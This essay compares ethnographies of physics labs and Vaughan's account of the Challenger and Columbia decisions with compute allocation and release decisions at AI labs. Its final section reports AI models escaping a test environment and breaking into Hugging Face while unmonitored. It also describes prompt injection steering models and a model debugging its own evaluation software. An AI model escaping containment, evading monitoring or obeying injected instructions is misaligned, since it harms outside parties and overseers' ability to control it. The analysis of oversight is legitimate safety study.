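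Careers also differed. Japanese universities organized research in *koza*, permanent groups under a professor, where people advanced predictably and seldom changed institutions. The Americans told Traweek that science was not democratic, so a majority should not choose its goals and groups should not have equal access to a lab's resources. Most Japanese physicists assumed the opposite on both points. Physicists in both countries considered their preferred virtues masculine, but the Americans valued independence and fierce competition, while the Japanese valued teamwork and looking after junior members. This difference supports Traweek's argument about gender much better than the acronyms do, because the same job can hardly require both sets of traits by nature.

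Traweek's comparison of SLAC and KEK could not separate the effects of Japanese culture from those of money, age and low status. Mikami (2021) reports in *The Value of the Map and the Place of STS* that KEK's accelerator was still unfinished when Traweek arrived in 1976, and that Japanese universities were trying to stop their students from earning degrees for research there. A new laboratory on the edge of its field might want a dependable detector in any country. Traweek could still show that particle physics does not have to be organized the way SLAC organized it. Mikami also warns that KEK has changed so much, after a merger in 1997 and its separation from the government in 2004, that Traweek's account no longer describes it.

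### A culture of no culture

In her book's best-known phrase, Traweek describes particle physics as "a culture of no culture, which longs passionately for a world without loose ends". Physicists believed that their results did not depend on anyone's nationality, sex or temperament. They tended to think the same about their community, so they saw its customs as plain good sense. Traweek showed some experimentalists her essay on their taste in problems and devices, and one of them returned it corrected in red ink. The experimentalists said the essay was accurate but found it odd that she wrote as if there were another way to think well.

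Physicists could nevertheless be passionate about their work. *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* describes physics as a calling, and *More than technical support* (2023), a study of the people who run teaching laboratories, takes this to mean that being a physicist is as much an identity as a source of income. This can be consistent with having no culture, because somebody with a calling to find facts that hold for everyone has good reason to play down local customs.

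In *Cartographies for Feminist STS*, the biologist Subramaniam (2021) describes a test of the idea. She and a colleague, Mary Wyer, asked professors and graduate students to name the unwritten rules of academic life. The students listed many, while the professors listed few or none. Subramaniam remembers that her department talked of students who had "the spark", though nobody could explain what it was or how to get it. The exercise shows why a researcher should not rely on senior people to describe how a place works. It doesn't prove that every rule the students listed existed, since anxious people may mistake accidents for rules.

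### Latour's objection and Roy's study of CERN

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who helped start the ethnography of laboratories, reviewed Traweek's book with some exasperation in *Postmodern?* (1990). He called her data "beautifully sensitive" and thought the chapter on detectors was the most original, but he thought she had explained the data with the wrong theory. She followed Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, in expecting a society's picture of the universe to reflect its social organization. For example, she suggested that physicists' daily terror of losing time was a mirror image of their vision of a universe beyond change and death.

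Latour replied that a detector brings people, money and particles together in a new arrangement rather than reflecting anything, and that a society that collides particles in giant machines differs from one that doesn't. He also complained that Traweek's chapters on careers had almost no connection to the physics. Both criticisms seem right, and the second is more useful for anyone planning a study. An ethnographer of AI labs would leave the same gap by describing hiring and status without finding out what an experiment was meant to settle. Latour's review doesn't undermine Traweek's observations about postdocs and gossip, which don't depend on Durkheim.

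Arpita Roy's *Unfinished Nature*, a book on CERN, gets closer to the technical work. Understanding Society finds it most interesting when Roy reports particular conversations with theorists, experimentalists, engineers and computer analysts, and less convincing when she turns to Marx and postmodern philosophy. Roy was studying CERN when an explosion in the accelerator tunnel in September 2008 interrupted work for about fourteen months. Traweek described people competing for a working machine. During a long breakdown, a fieldworker can see which groups are able to carry on without the machine and whose plans come first when it restarts.

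### Computing power as beamtime

An AI lab's scarce machine is its stock of specialized chips, usually called GPUs, which researchers need for nearly every experiment. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training of released models. Calvin French-Owen, the engineer who wrote about his year at OpenAI, said that almost every other cost was negligible compared with the cost of GPUs.

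Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described how the company allocates its chips in an interview that Business Insider reported in October 2025. Senior leaders divide the chips between research and products, and the heads of research then choose among projects. A small team finds chips for new projects by looking for old projects that are winding down. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering" because people keep bringing ideas that deserve approval. A group leader at SLAC would have found this process familiar, including the advantage it gives to people who can make an idea sound exciting. An ethnographer could follow several requests for chips from the first conversation to the first result and note who had to vouch for each.

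AI labs need the same chips for research and for serving customers. Physics offers no guidance here, because nobody outside SLAC was paying by the month to use the beam. When a new image generator became popular in March 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI's GPUs were "melting", and the company temporarily limited its use. Brockman later said that OpenAI had also taken computing power from research to meet the demand. Physicists lost beamtime to other experiments, and could at least argue that those experiments were worse physics. It is much harder to object on scientific grounds when an AI researcher may lose machine time to customers whose payments help to buy the next chips.

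### The promise to the superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. The company said it would give the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

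The promise was less definite than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 two years later. The promise covered a fifth of what the company had "secured to date", so the team would still get 20 units, less than 7 percent of the 300. Many people probably took it to mean a fifth of whatever the company had, which would be 60 units by then. If the company meant to spread a single year's use of the 20 units over four years, the team would get 5 units at a time, less than 2 percent of the 300. A percentage also doesn't specify whether the chips are new or old, or who has to wait when a product launch needs them.

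Fortune reported that the team asked for more chips repeatedly, so it probably had a use for them. Most research teams may have had requests refused, and this one may have stood out because of a public promise. Traweek's work suggests another explanation. If machine time depends on a leader's reputation and persuasiveness, the team may have suffered when Sutskever lost influence after voting to remove Altman in November 2023. A dated list of every team's requests and the decisions on them would help distinguish these explanations. Refusals that began before November would count against the explanation based on Sutskever's influence, and refusals that clustered around product launches would suggest that the chips were needed to serve customers.

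The dispute also shows how an official account can differ from the way people get resources. A newcomer who read the announcement in 2023 could have concluded that safety research had a protected budget. After two years of watching who got chips, the same person might have concluded something else, and that could affect which projects young researchers choose long after the team has gone.

### Fellows, stories and reputations

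AI labs have an equivalent of the postdoc. Anthropic's call for fellows in December 2025 offered four months of research with a mentor, a weekly stipend of $3,850 and about $15,000 a month for computing. The company reported that more than 40 percent of its first group had since joined it full-time. Such a fellow has a small guaranteed share of machine time and a short time to impress people. A researcher could ask fellows and their mentors what earns a job offer, questioning the fellows in both their first and last weeks. If the fellows mention careful work at first and visibility at the end, they have learned a view of what earns an offer that was probably not in the program's description.

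Newcomers also learn some of this from stories. In a 2023 Wired article on OpenAI, Steven Levy describes how Alec Radford, then 23, trained a language model on two billion Reddit comments and failed. His colleagues let him continue, and his later experiments led to the first GPT model. Brockman recalled the attitude as "Alec is great, let him do his thing". The story encourages people to take risks, but neither it nor the talk of "the spark" shows a newcomer how to become someone whose failures others will forgive.

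French-Owen called OpenAI "very meritocratic" because it promoted people who had good ideas and could carry them out. He may be right, but physicists at SLAC believed the same of their own community, and that belief does not show how anyone there judged an idea before the results came in. Published papers do little to help outsiders learn who did the important work. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models, for example, lists more than 3,000 authors. Anyone who wants to know which of them mattered most to the work has to ask around, as Delfanti's experimentalists would expect.

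### Comparing two AI labs

A study of a single lab cannot show which of its habits come from the technology and which from the people who run it. Following Traweek's comparison of SLAC and KEK, an ethnographer could choose two labs that train similar models but allocate their chips differently. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, might be one of them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that anyone there with an idea could use the training chips without approval. This was a founder's account of an organization much smaller than OpenAI. A fieldworker would have to find out whether junior staff did use the chips this way, and whether they still can.

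Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI would repeat Traweek's difficulty, because the two labs differ in country, size and supply of chips at once. A comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic would be less dramatic but easier to interpret, because both are in San Francisco and hire from much the same group of people, some of whom have worked at both. An ethnographer could follow the same kind of request for computing time at each lab, such as one for a junior safety researcher's first large experiment, and record how long it waited, who had to agree and what it displaced. Subramaniam's exercise on unwritten rules would take an afternoon at either lab and could be done with employees outside work.

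In *Searching for how Epistemic Power is Made, Appropriated, Circulated, and Challenged*, an interview with Duygu Kaşdoğan and Kim Fortun, Traweek recalls telling the anthropologist Gregory Bateson that people at SLAC had at least three versions of the laboratory's past. He answered that they must have three versions of its future. An ethnographer at an AI lab could ask staff in research, safety and product teams how the lab began and what its chips should be doing in two years. At KEK, some physicists used Traweek's presence as an excuse to speak English, which let them discuss their seniors without a confrontation. An outsider at an AI lab might similarly hear answers that colleagues do not give each other.

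If similar requests took a week at one lab and four months at the other, a shortage of chips could still explain the difference. But the slower lab would find it much harder to blame the technology if both labs were equally short of chips.

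## Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged seals

Physicists at SLAC could tinker with a detector until they understood an odd result, but NASA's engineers could not do that with a shuttle booster in flight. They learned how its seals had behaved only after ships recovered the empty booster from the Atlantic and technicians took it apart, sometimes with the next launch a few weeks away. Vaughan wanted to know why they kept flying after they found damage that the design did not allow for.

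### Two rubber rings in a steel joint

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle at launch. Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built them, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each booster consisted of four fuel-filled steel cases stacked on end, the rim of one fitting into a slot in the next. Two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each joint to keep the burning gas in, and putty protected the rubber from the heat. Crews assembled these "field joints" at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. A similar joint connected the nozzle.

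The rings had to move to seal the joint. At ignition, rising pressure had to push the primary ring into the gap between the steel parts within a fraction of a second. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring had to do the same. Thiokol expected the pressure to squeeze the gap shut, but in a 1977 test the gap opened by as much as 0.052 inch, which could leave the secondary ring touching nothing. According to the Presidential Commission on the accident, Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause serious trouble, but Marshall's engineers were alarmed. In January 1979 John Miller, who headed Marshall's solid rocket branch, signed a memo calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", and the Commission found no reply. The two groups were still arguing about how far the joint opened when Challenger made its last flight.

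### The misconduct explanation

In December 1985 the organizers of a conference panel asked Vaughan for a paper on secrecy in organizations, according to Times Higher Education. Challenger broke up the next month, and the Commission's hearings seemed to give her a perfect case. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, had placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle in July 1985 because of seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. Officials had also waived a requirement that critical parts have a backup. In its ordinary sense, "waived" suggests that managers knew the rules and set them aside to keep to the schedule. If they did, the records should show people hiding the damage or going around the required reviews.

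At NASA, the waiver of the backup requirement was a signed document with a technical justification. A constraint still allowed a launch, but Mulloy told the Commission that it obliged him to "address" the problem at the next review. When the chairman, William Rogers, asked whether that meant thinking about the problem, Mulloy said it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within past experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. His answer may have been self-serving, but the records support part of it. A week after a flight with unusually bad damage in January 1985, he sent an urgent message ordering a recap of every known case of erosion for the next review, which he probably would not have done if he wanted to hide the damage.

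Vaughan, quoted by Aerossurance, says she began to suspect that the disputed decisions were "normative to NASA insiders". She called the process behind them the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from expected performance. "Deviance" here refers mainly to the joint, which did not behave as its designers had expected.

### Five steps, repeated

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a sequence that the people working on the boosters repeatedly went through. They saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched.

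On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Nobody mentioned it at the reviews for the next flight. Marshall did acknowledge a danger in December 1982, but because of new tests rather than the erosion. The tests had convinced its managers that the secondary ring might not work once the joint opened, so they changed the joint's rating from "Criticality 1R", meaning it had a backup, to "Criticality 1", meaning one failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA headquarters approved a waiver for the joint the following March, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

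The Commission's records clearly show three later rounds. NASA's flight names from this period follow no obvious order, so the dates are easier to follow.

| Step | After flight 41-B, February 1984 (57°F) | After flight 51-C, January 1985 (53°F) | After flight 51-B, April 1985 (75°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | Erosion of primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Gas past the primary rings in two field joints; heat on a secondary ring | A nozzle's primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inch; its secondary ring lost 0.032 inch |
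| Acknowledgment | Thiokol and Marshall opened problem reports | Mulloy ordered the recap of all erosion | Marshall imposed the launch constraint |
| Review | Worst possible erosion put at 0.090 inch; a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed in a laboratory | Thiokol said cold had made leakage more likely and could do so again | Engineers blamed a leak check at too low a pressure |
| Acceptance | Top-level review accepted "some O-ring gas impingement" | Top-level review called the risk acceptable | Mulloy waived the constraint for each flight |
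| Next launch after acceptance | April 6, 1984 | April 12, 1985 | July 29, 1985 |

Each column looks fairly reasonable on its own. Engineers had measured the damage and calculated a limit, and the damage to the field joints was within it. But the original design allowed for no erosion at all. Engineers calculated the limit after erosion had appeared, and in 1984 it left a margin of only 0.005 inch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's growing record of past damage to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit whatever damage the latest flight had sustained.

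One of the remedies made the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians blew air between the rings to check for leaks. In early 1984 NASA raised the pressure of this check to 200 pounds per square inch in the field joints, so that the putty could not hide a bad ring. The higher pressure also left holes in the putty that could let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. One of the first nine flights had known damage in a field joint, compared with six of the 15 flights between the change and Challenger's last launch. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent as the pressure went up. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings were in place.

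The case for calling all of this ordinary engineering judgment is weakest after flight 51-B, when a ring lost nearly twice as much rubber as the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it should have been suspect for the field joint too. He answered that the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and that the leak check had missed a ring that could never have sealed. The engineers took the failed prediction as a reason to change the leak check and kept using the analysis.

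In August 1985, a briefing at NASA headquarters described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force, which considered 43 new designs for the joint. In December, Thiokol formally asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who had proposed this in a memo to his superior at Thiokol, testified that Marshall had wanted the problem closed in the first place. When Rogers asked why he would close it, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry dated January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later called this a clerical error.

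### The night of January 27

The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight was 53°F. Engineers calculated this and the other joint temperatures given here rather than measuring them. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, had begun a memo about the seals in October with the word "HELP!" He now called a meeting of engineers in Utah, and they decided they were against launching.

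The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Florida time and connected Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. According to testimony collected by the Presidential Commission, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that cold rubber would be slow to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring took more than about 0.17 second to seal, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to take over. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

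Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past the primary rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53°F flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that the shuttle might have to wait until April.

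Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend launching. When Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked on the call whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The joints were at about 31°F the next morning, and one in the right booster failed.

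Lund told the Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that on this night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His testimony fits Vaughan's account. After 24 launches, flying was normal, and people who wanted to stop a launch needed a kind of evidence that they had never needed to approve one. Sheila Widnall, an engineer on the board that investigated Columbia, later raised a similar point with Vaughan. Engineers follow an unwritten rule that they must support their claims with numbers, and every safe flight adds numbers in favor of flying.

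### Why it seemed acceptable

In *System Effects*, Vaughan divides her explanation into three parts. One is the work group, the engineers and managers who handled the boosters. The signs of danger they saw were often mixed, because several clean flights might follow a damaged one and make a repair seem to have worked. Signs could also look weak, as when Thiokol attributed the January 1985 damage partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which nobody expected to see again soon. By late 1985 erosion was so frequent that it had become routine, and people took it as proof that the joint was behaving as predicted. Each safe return supported this belief, but it was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If every launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe launches would still happen more than a third of the time.

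Outsiders could have corrected the group. Vaughan says that the group's commitment to its earlier decisions is "insufficient to explain" what happened, in a sentence from her book reproduced in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*. She also points to a wider "culture of production", in which NASA's people had come to see cost, schedule and procedure as part of good engineering. This culture went back to at least 1973, when NASA's selection board ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, but the company won the contract because it was cheapest. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after four flights, and Congress and the White House expected it to run like a transport service.

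Despite schedule pressure, NASA stopped flying to repair problems it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. In Vaughan's account, the pressure mattered most for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, because they never got the time a thorough analysis required. One headquarters official told the Commission that people in the program had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

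The remaining part is structural secrecy, her term for how an organization's layers and divisions keep information from people who need it, without anyone hiding it. Every flight went through four levels of review, from the contractors up to headquarters, and each level relied on the analysis it received from below. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing that linked the cold to leakage was cut to a single chart for the top level, and temperature did not appear on the chart. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston, found after the accident that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so it had never entered his office's anomaly log. NASA's safety staff might have noticed, but they relied on the shuttle program for money and information, and NASA had cut their numbers.

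Vaughan goes too far when she writes that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and that the real question was how they judged the risk. After the accident, John Young, who headed the astronaut office, wrote of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Her point holds better for the officials who reviewed flights. Several of them had heard about erosion, and each time they were told it was acceptable.

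### Whose deviance?

Popular accounts often reverse Vaughan's argument. SuperSummary, a study guide, says normalization happens when rules "are deemed stupid or cumbersome and set aside". The American patient-safety website PSNet, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), describes a tendency toward secrecy and a habit of dismissing unwelcome test results. Even Columbia Magazine, in an article based on an interview with her, calls the norms at NASA "safety protocols".

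Stricter enforcement may help where people skip a checklist until nobody remembers it, but it would have done much less at NASA, where the boosters' managers held the required reviews, wrote the justifications and collected the signatures. Vaughan argues that this diligence made matters worse, because people who had followed every procedure felt sure they had done everything possible for safety.

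The managers did not follow every rule. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and his office apparently never learned of this one. People also disagreed about what some rules meant. During the break in the teleconference, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, objected that the booster was qualified only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. Mulloy may have been right about the wording, but McDonald better understood the limit's purpose.

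### Does the account excuse people?

Although Vaughan attributes the decision to culture and structure, she writes in a chapter of the Columbia report that individuals "always must assume responsibility for their actions". She adds that replacing them will not repair the organization. The Commission was blunter about the managers' part, concluding that those at Thiokol reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

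That answer explains the years before the launch better than the last night. A long record of accepted damage helps explain why Mulloy thought Thiokol's argument was weak, but not why Reinartz told nobody above him in the launch chain that the contractor had first recommended against launching. His deputy, Judson Lovingood, worked in the same culture and hierarchy and had recommended alerting Aldrich. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the seals. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level. The launch director later said that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known, though it would have been hard for him to say anything else after the accident.

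The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the flights to "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan replies in her chapter that a Russian roulette player knows he may be about to die, whereas NASA's people thought they were safe. This is a good answer to a charge of recklessness, but Feynman's main criticism was that people took survival as evidence that the risk had fallen, and lowered their standards because they "got away with it last time". Vaughan describes the same mistake, and she and Feynman differ mostly on how much blame it deserves.

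### Power and the engineers who objected

Vaughan's description of a shared belief can also obscure how little some engineers shared it. Miller's 1979 memo, written by his Marshall colleague Leon Ray, rejected the design before the shuttle first flew. On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Ebeling came to think the company should stop shipping motors. When a member of the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

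Most of these people had still gone along with the flights for years. Boisjoly testified that he was comfortable with flying under normal conditions, because tests showed that the ring kept contact in the first instants after ignition. He objected that night to launching in the cold. Vaughan is therefore right that acceptance extended well into engineering, but it seems to have been weakest among those who knew the joint best and had the least say. She partly concedes this in her chapter of the Columbia report, where she calls the dominant view at NASA "the managerial view". In *System Effects* she faults the Commission for leaving out managers' power over engineers, so she evidently came to think that this power needed more attention than it had received.

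### The danger of hindsight

An investigator who knows which part failed can always find warnings about it. The link between cold and damage is the best-known example. On the night before the launch, the participants compared only the flights with damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

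The famous chart, drawn afterward, makes the link with cold look more obvious than it was. Those figures cover only the field joints, but the Commission's own table also lists the nozzle joints. If we include them, ten of the 19 warmer flights with recovered boosters had some erosion, leakage or heating. All four cold flights also came after the increase in leak-check pressure, which people already knew could cause erosion. Among flights after that change, field joints had problems on all four cold ones and two of the 11 warm ones. A careful check would probably still have found the link, but nobody at NASA or Thiokol made one.

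Vaughan's terms are open to the same objection, since it is easier to call a signal "weak" once one knows that people ignored it. She warns about hindsight herself, and she guards against it mainly by comparing the seals with problems that NASA did stop to fix under the same budget and schedule. A fuller test would also count the problems that NASA accepted in the same way and that never hurt anyone. If there were hundreds of them, normalization may be common in organizations that fly experimental machines, and finding it would not be enough to predict which problem will cause an accident.

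### Columbia as a partial test

Vaughan had predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her book. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the external tank had struck the left wing shortly after launch, 16 days earlier. Engineers had asked for satellite images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused because they regarded foam damage as something to repair after landing.

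The history of the foam resembled that of the O-rings. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam hitting the orbiter, yet foam had been falling off for years, and each safe landing made it look more harmless. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this a lower classification than earlier, similar cases and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight. Some of the remedies adopted after Challenger had also failed. The Commission had asked for an independent safety office with authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at its centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

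This was hardly an independent test, because Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, read Vaughan's book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. Vaughan testified in April, advised the investigators, and joined the paid staff that summer. Some accounts imply that she was a member of the board, but she never was. An early outline of the report already followed her three-part explanation. Her chapter also contains at least one error about Challenger. She writes that NASA downgraded the joint from Criticality 1 to 1R, but the Commission's documents show that the change was from 1R to 1 and that some people continued to use the 1R label.

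Still, some of the evidence went against Vaughan's account. Thiokol's engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the seals, but the board found no similar memos about the foam. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles even before the first flight, so its shift from alarm to acceptance was less pronounced. The board also found an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules, which doesn't fit an account in which people followed procedure. In April, Vaughan told the board that she saw no direct effect of schedule pressure on the foam decisions. One of the board's investigators later found evidence of such an effect, which made the two accidents more alike than she had thought.

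Several of NASA's leaders, most of them trained as engineers, did not know how to change a culture. The agency hired a contractor to survey employees, and only 40 percent responded. Vaughan thought a survey could not reveal what insiders took for granted. At a dinner at headquarters, she suggested that NASA pay ethnographers to work throughout the agency and replace them every year, before they got used to the place.

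Forty years after Challenger, Vaughan still emphasizes that engineers could not watch the O-rings in flight and that they tried to fix whatever problems they found afterward. According to Columbia Magazine's summary of her argument, the people who warned about the cold lacked the data to persuade NASA. On the night of the teleconference, Boisjoly said he and Thompson had been trying to get more data on cold rubber since October. Hardly anyone had treated that work as urgent, because NASA had already decided the erosion was acceptable.

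## Looking for the same drift in decisions to release AI models

Several writers have accused AI companies of repeating what Vaughan found at NASA, but none has shown the pattern as she defined it. Showing it would require evidence that people at a lab saw a particular problem, reviewed it, accepted it, and then judged the next case by what they had already accepted.

### The accusation

One version comes from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in a December 2025 essay whose main argument Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger says that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and let it trigger real actions, although a model may not follow its instructions, especially when an attacker has hidden other instructions in the text it reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time the companies drop human checks because "it worked last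 time". He says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

People at NASA made that mistake too, but it is only one part of Vaughan's account. Rehberger describes many companies gradually trusting a product more, but his account has no measured anomaly or formal review like those Vaughan found. He also writes mainly about how companies use models, and much less about how a lab decides to release one. Willison explains the concept as "ignoring safety protocols", a popular reading that reverses Vaughan's argument.

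A 2026 forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, makes a more specific charge against Anthropic. The company's safety framework sorts safeguards into levels that get stricter as models become more capable. According to the post, Anthropic promised in September 2023 to define level 4 before training models that needed level 3. Claude Opus 4 triggered level 3 in May 2025, and level 4 was still undefined in April 2026. Anthropic had replaced the 2023 framework in October 2024, so a researcher would have to check whether the promise was still in force. Even if it was, the overdue definition does not show that anyone explained away an anomaly, because people can break a promise knowingly.

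The post's other example is closer to Vaughan because people recorded a danger and went ahead. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company acknowledged this as a potential risk in the model's system card, the document a lab publishes about a model's tests, and said it was monitoring the risk. The post adds that nobody independently checked the affected software, but the lack of any mention in the card doesn't prove that. One release also isn't enough to show normalization. A researcher would have to show that staff did the same for the next model, with less discussion, because they had already done it for this one.

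### From flight review to release decision

Before a shuttle flight, Thiokol presented its analysis and officials at successive levels approved it. The night before Challenger's last launch, Marshall asked for Thiokol's recommendation in writing, and a Thiokol vice president signed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a shorter chain. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise, but their agreement isn't required. Thiokol and NASA were at least separate organizations, though this helped little when Thiokol wanted to please NASA, its customer.

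The evidence for release decisions comes mostly from model evaluations. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper examinations to check those tests. This is sensible, but it also means that the release schedule influences what kind of evidence people collect, much as the flight schedule did at NASA.

The framework sets limits in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level it needs them during development as well, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

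These limits work differently from the design of the shuttle's joint, which allowed for no erosion at all. OpenAI expects its models to reach High, so a researcher who counts every crossed threshold as deviance will include models that developed as expected. The equivalent of a burned O-ring would be a safeguard that failed when people were relying on it, or a model that did something its developers had trained it not to do.

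### Three changes to the rules

Vaughan's sequence gives a researcher something to check whenever a lab revises its framework.

| Change | Stated reason | Did an anomaly come first? | What is known of the review? | Did the change set a new baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: stops tracking long-range autonomy as a main category | Its account of the danger was not mature enough | OpenAI mentioned none | The published reason | Yes |
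| Anthropic, early 2026: drops its pledge to stop training if it can't guarantee adequate safety measures | Competition and lack of regulation | No, the reason concerned rivals and governments | The published reasons | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026: requires live monitoring of its most capable training runs and starts rewriting the framework | A break-in by its own models, and a new model that might be Critical | Yes | OpenAI investigated and published some findings | Yes, a stricter one |

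Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI had tracked it as part of a broader category, but in April 2025 moved it to a list of subjects for further research. Fifteen months later, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In hindsight, the reclassification looks a little like NASA's decision to give the foam strike of October 2002 a lower rating. However, NASA was rating something that had already happened, while OpenAI gave no sign of having seen such an escape before the reclassification. OpenAI also did not drop the subject, since it still required a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against what a model's developers intended, for any model rated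 High in a main category.

Anthropic's dropped pledge is a poor example of normalization for a different reason. Vaughan's concept explains how people come to accept a greater risk without realizing it, whereas a company can openly abandon a commitment because keeping it is too burdensome. Critics may well be right to condemn such a decision.

The third change began with an anomaly, and OpenAI responded by tightening its rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated it. The new monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and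 adds about 20 percent to the computing a run needs. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and put its largest training run on hold.

Astra's own case is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 7 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that by September 3 the company had released the model as GPT-6 Astra after extra safety testing. Within four weeks, the case had gone through the steps Vaughan describes, in the same order: a sign of danger, an acknowledgment, a review, an acceptance and a launch.

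In that time, OpenAI had changed its safeguards as well as its opinion of the risk. Its safety overview for the model lists monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that can block even internal use. The framework also allowed work to continue once adequate safeguards had been set out on paper.

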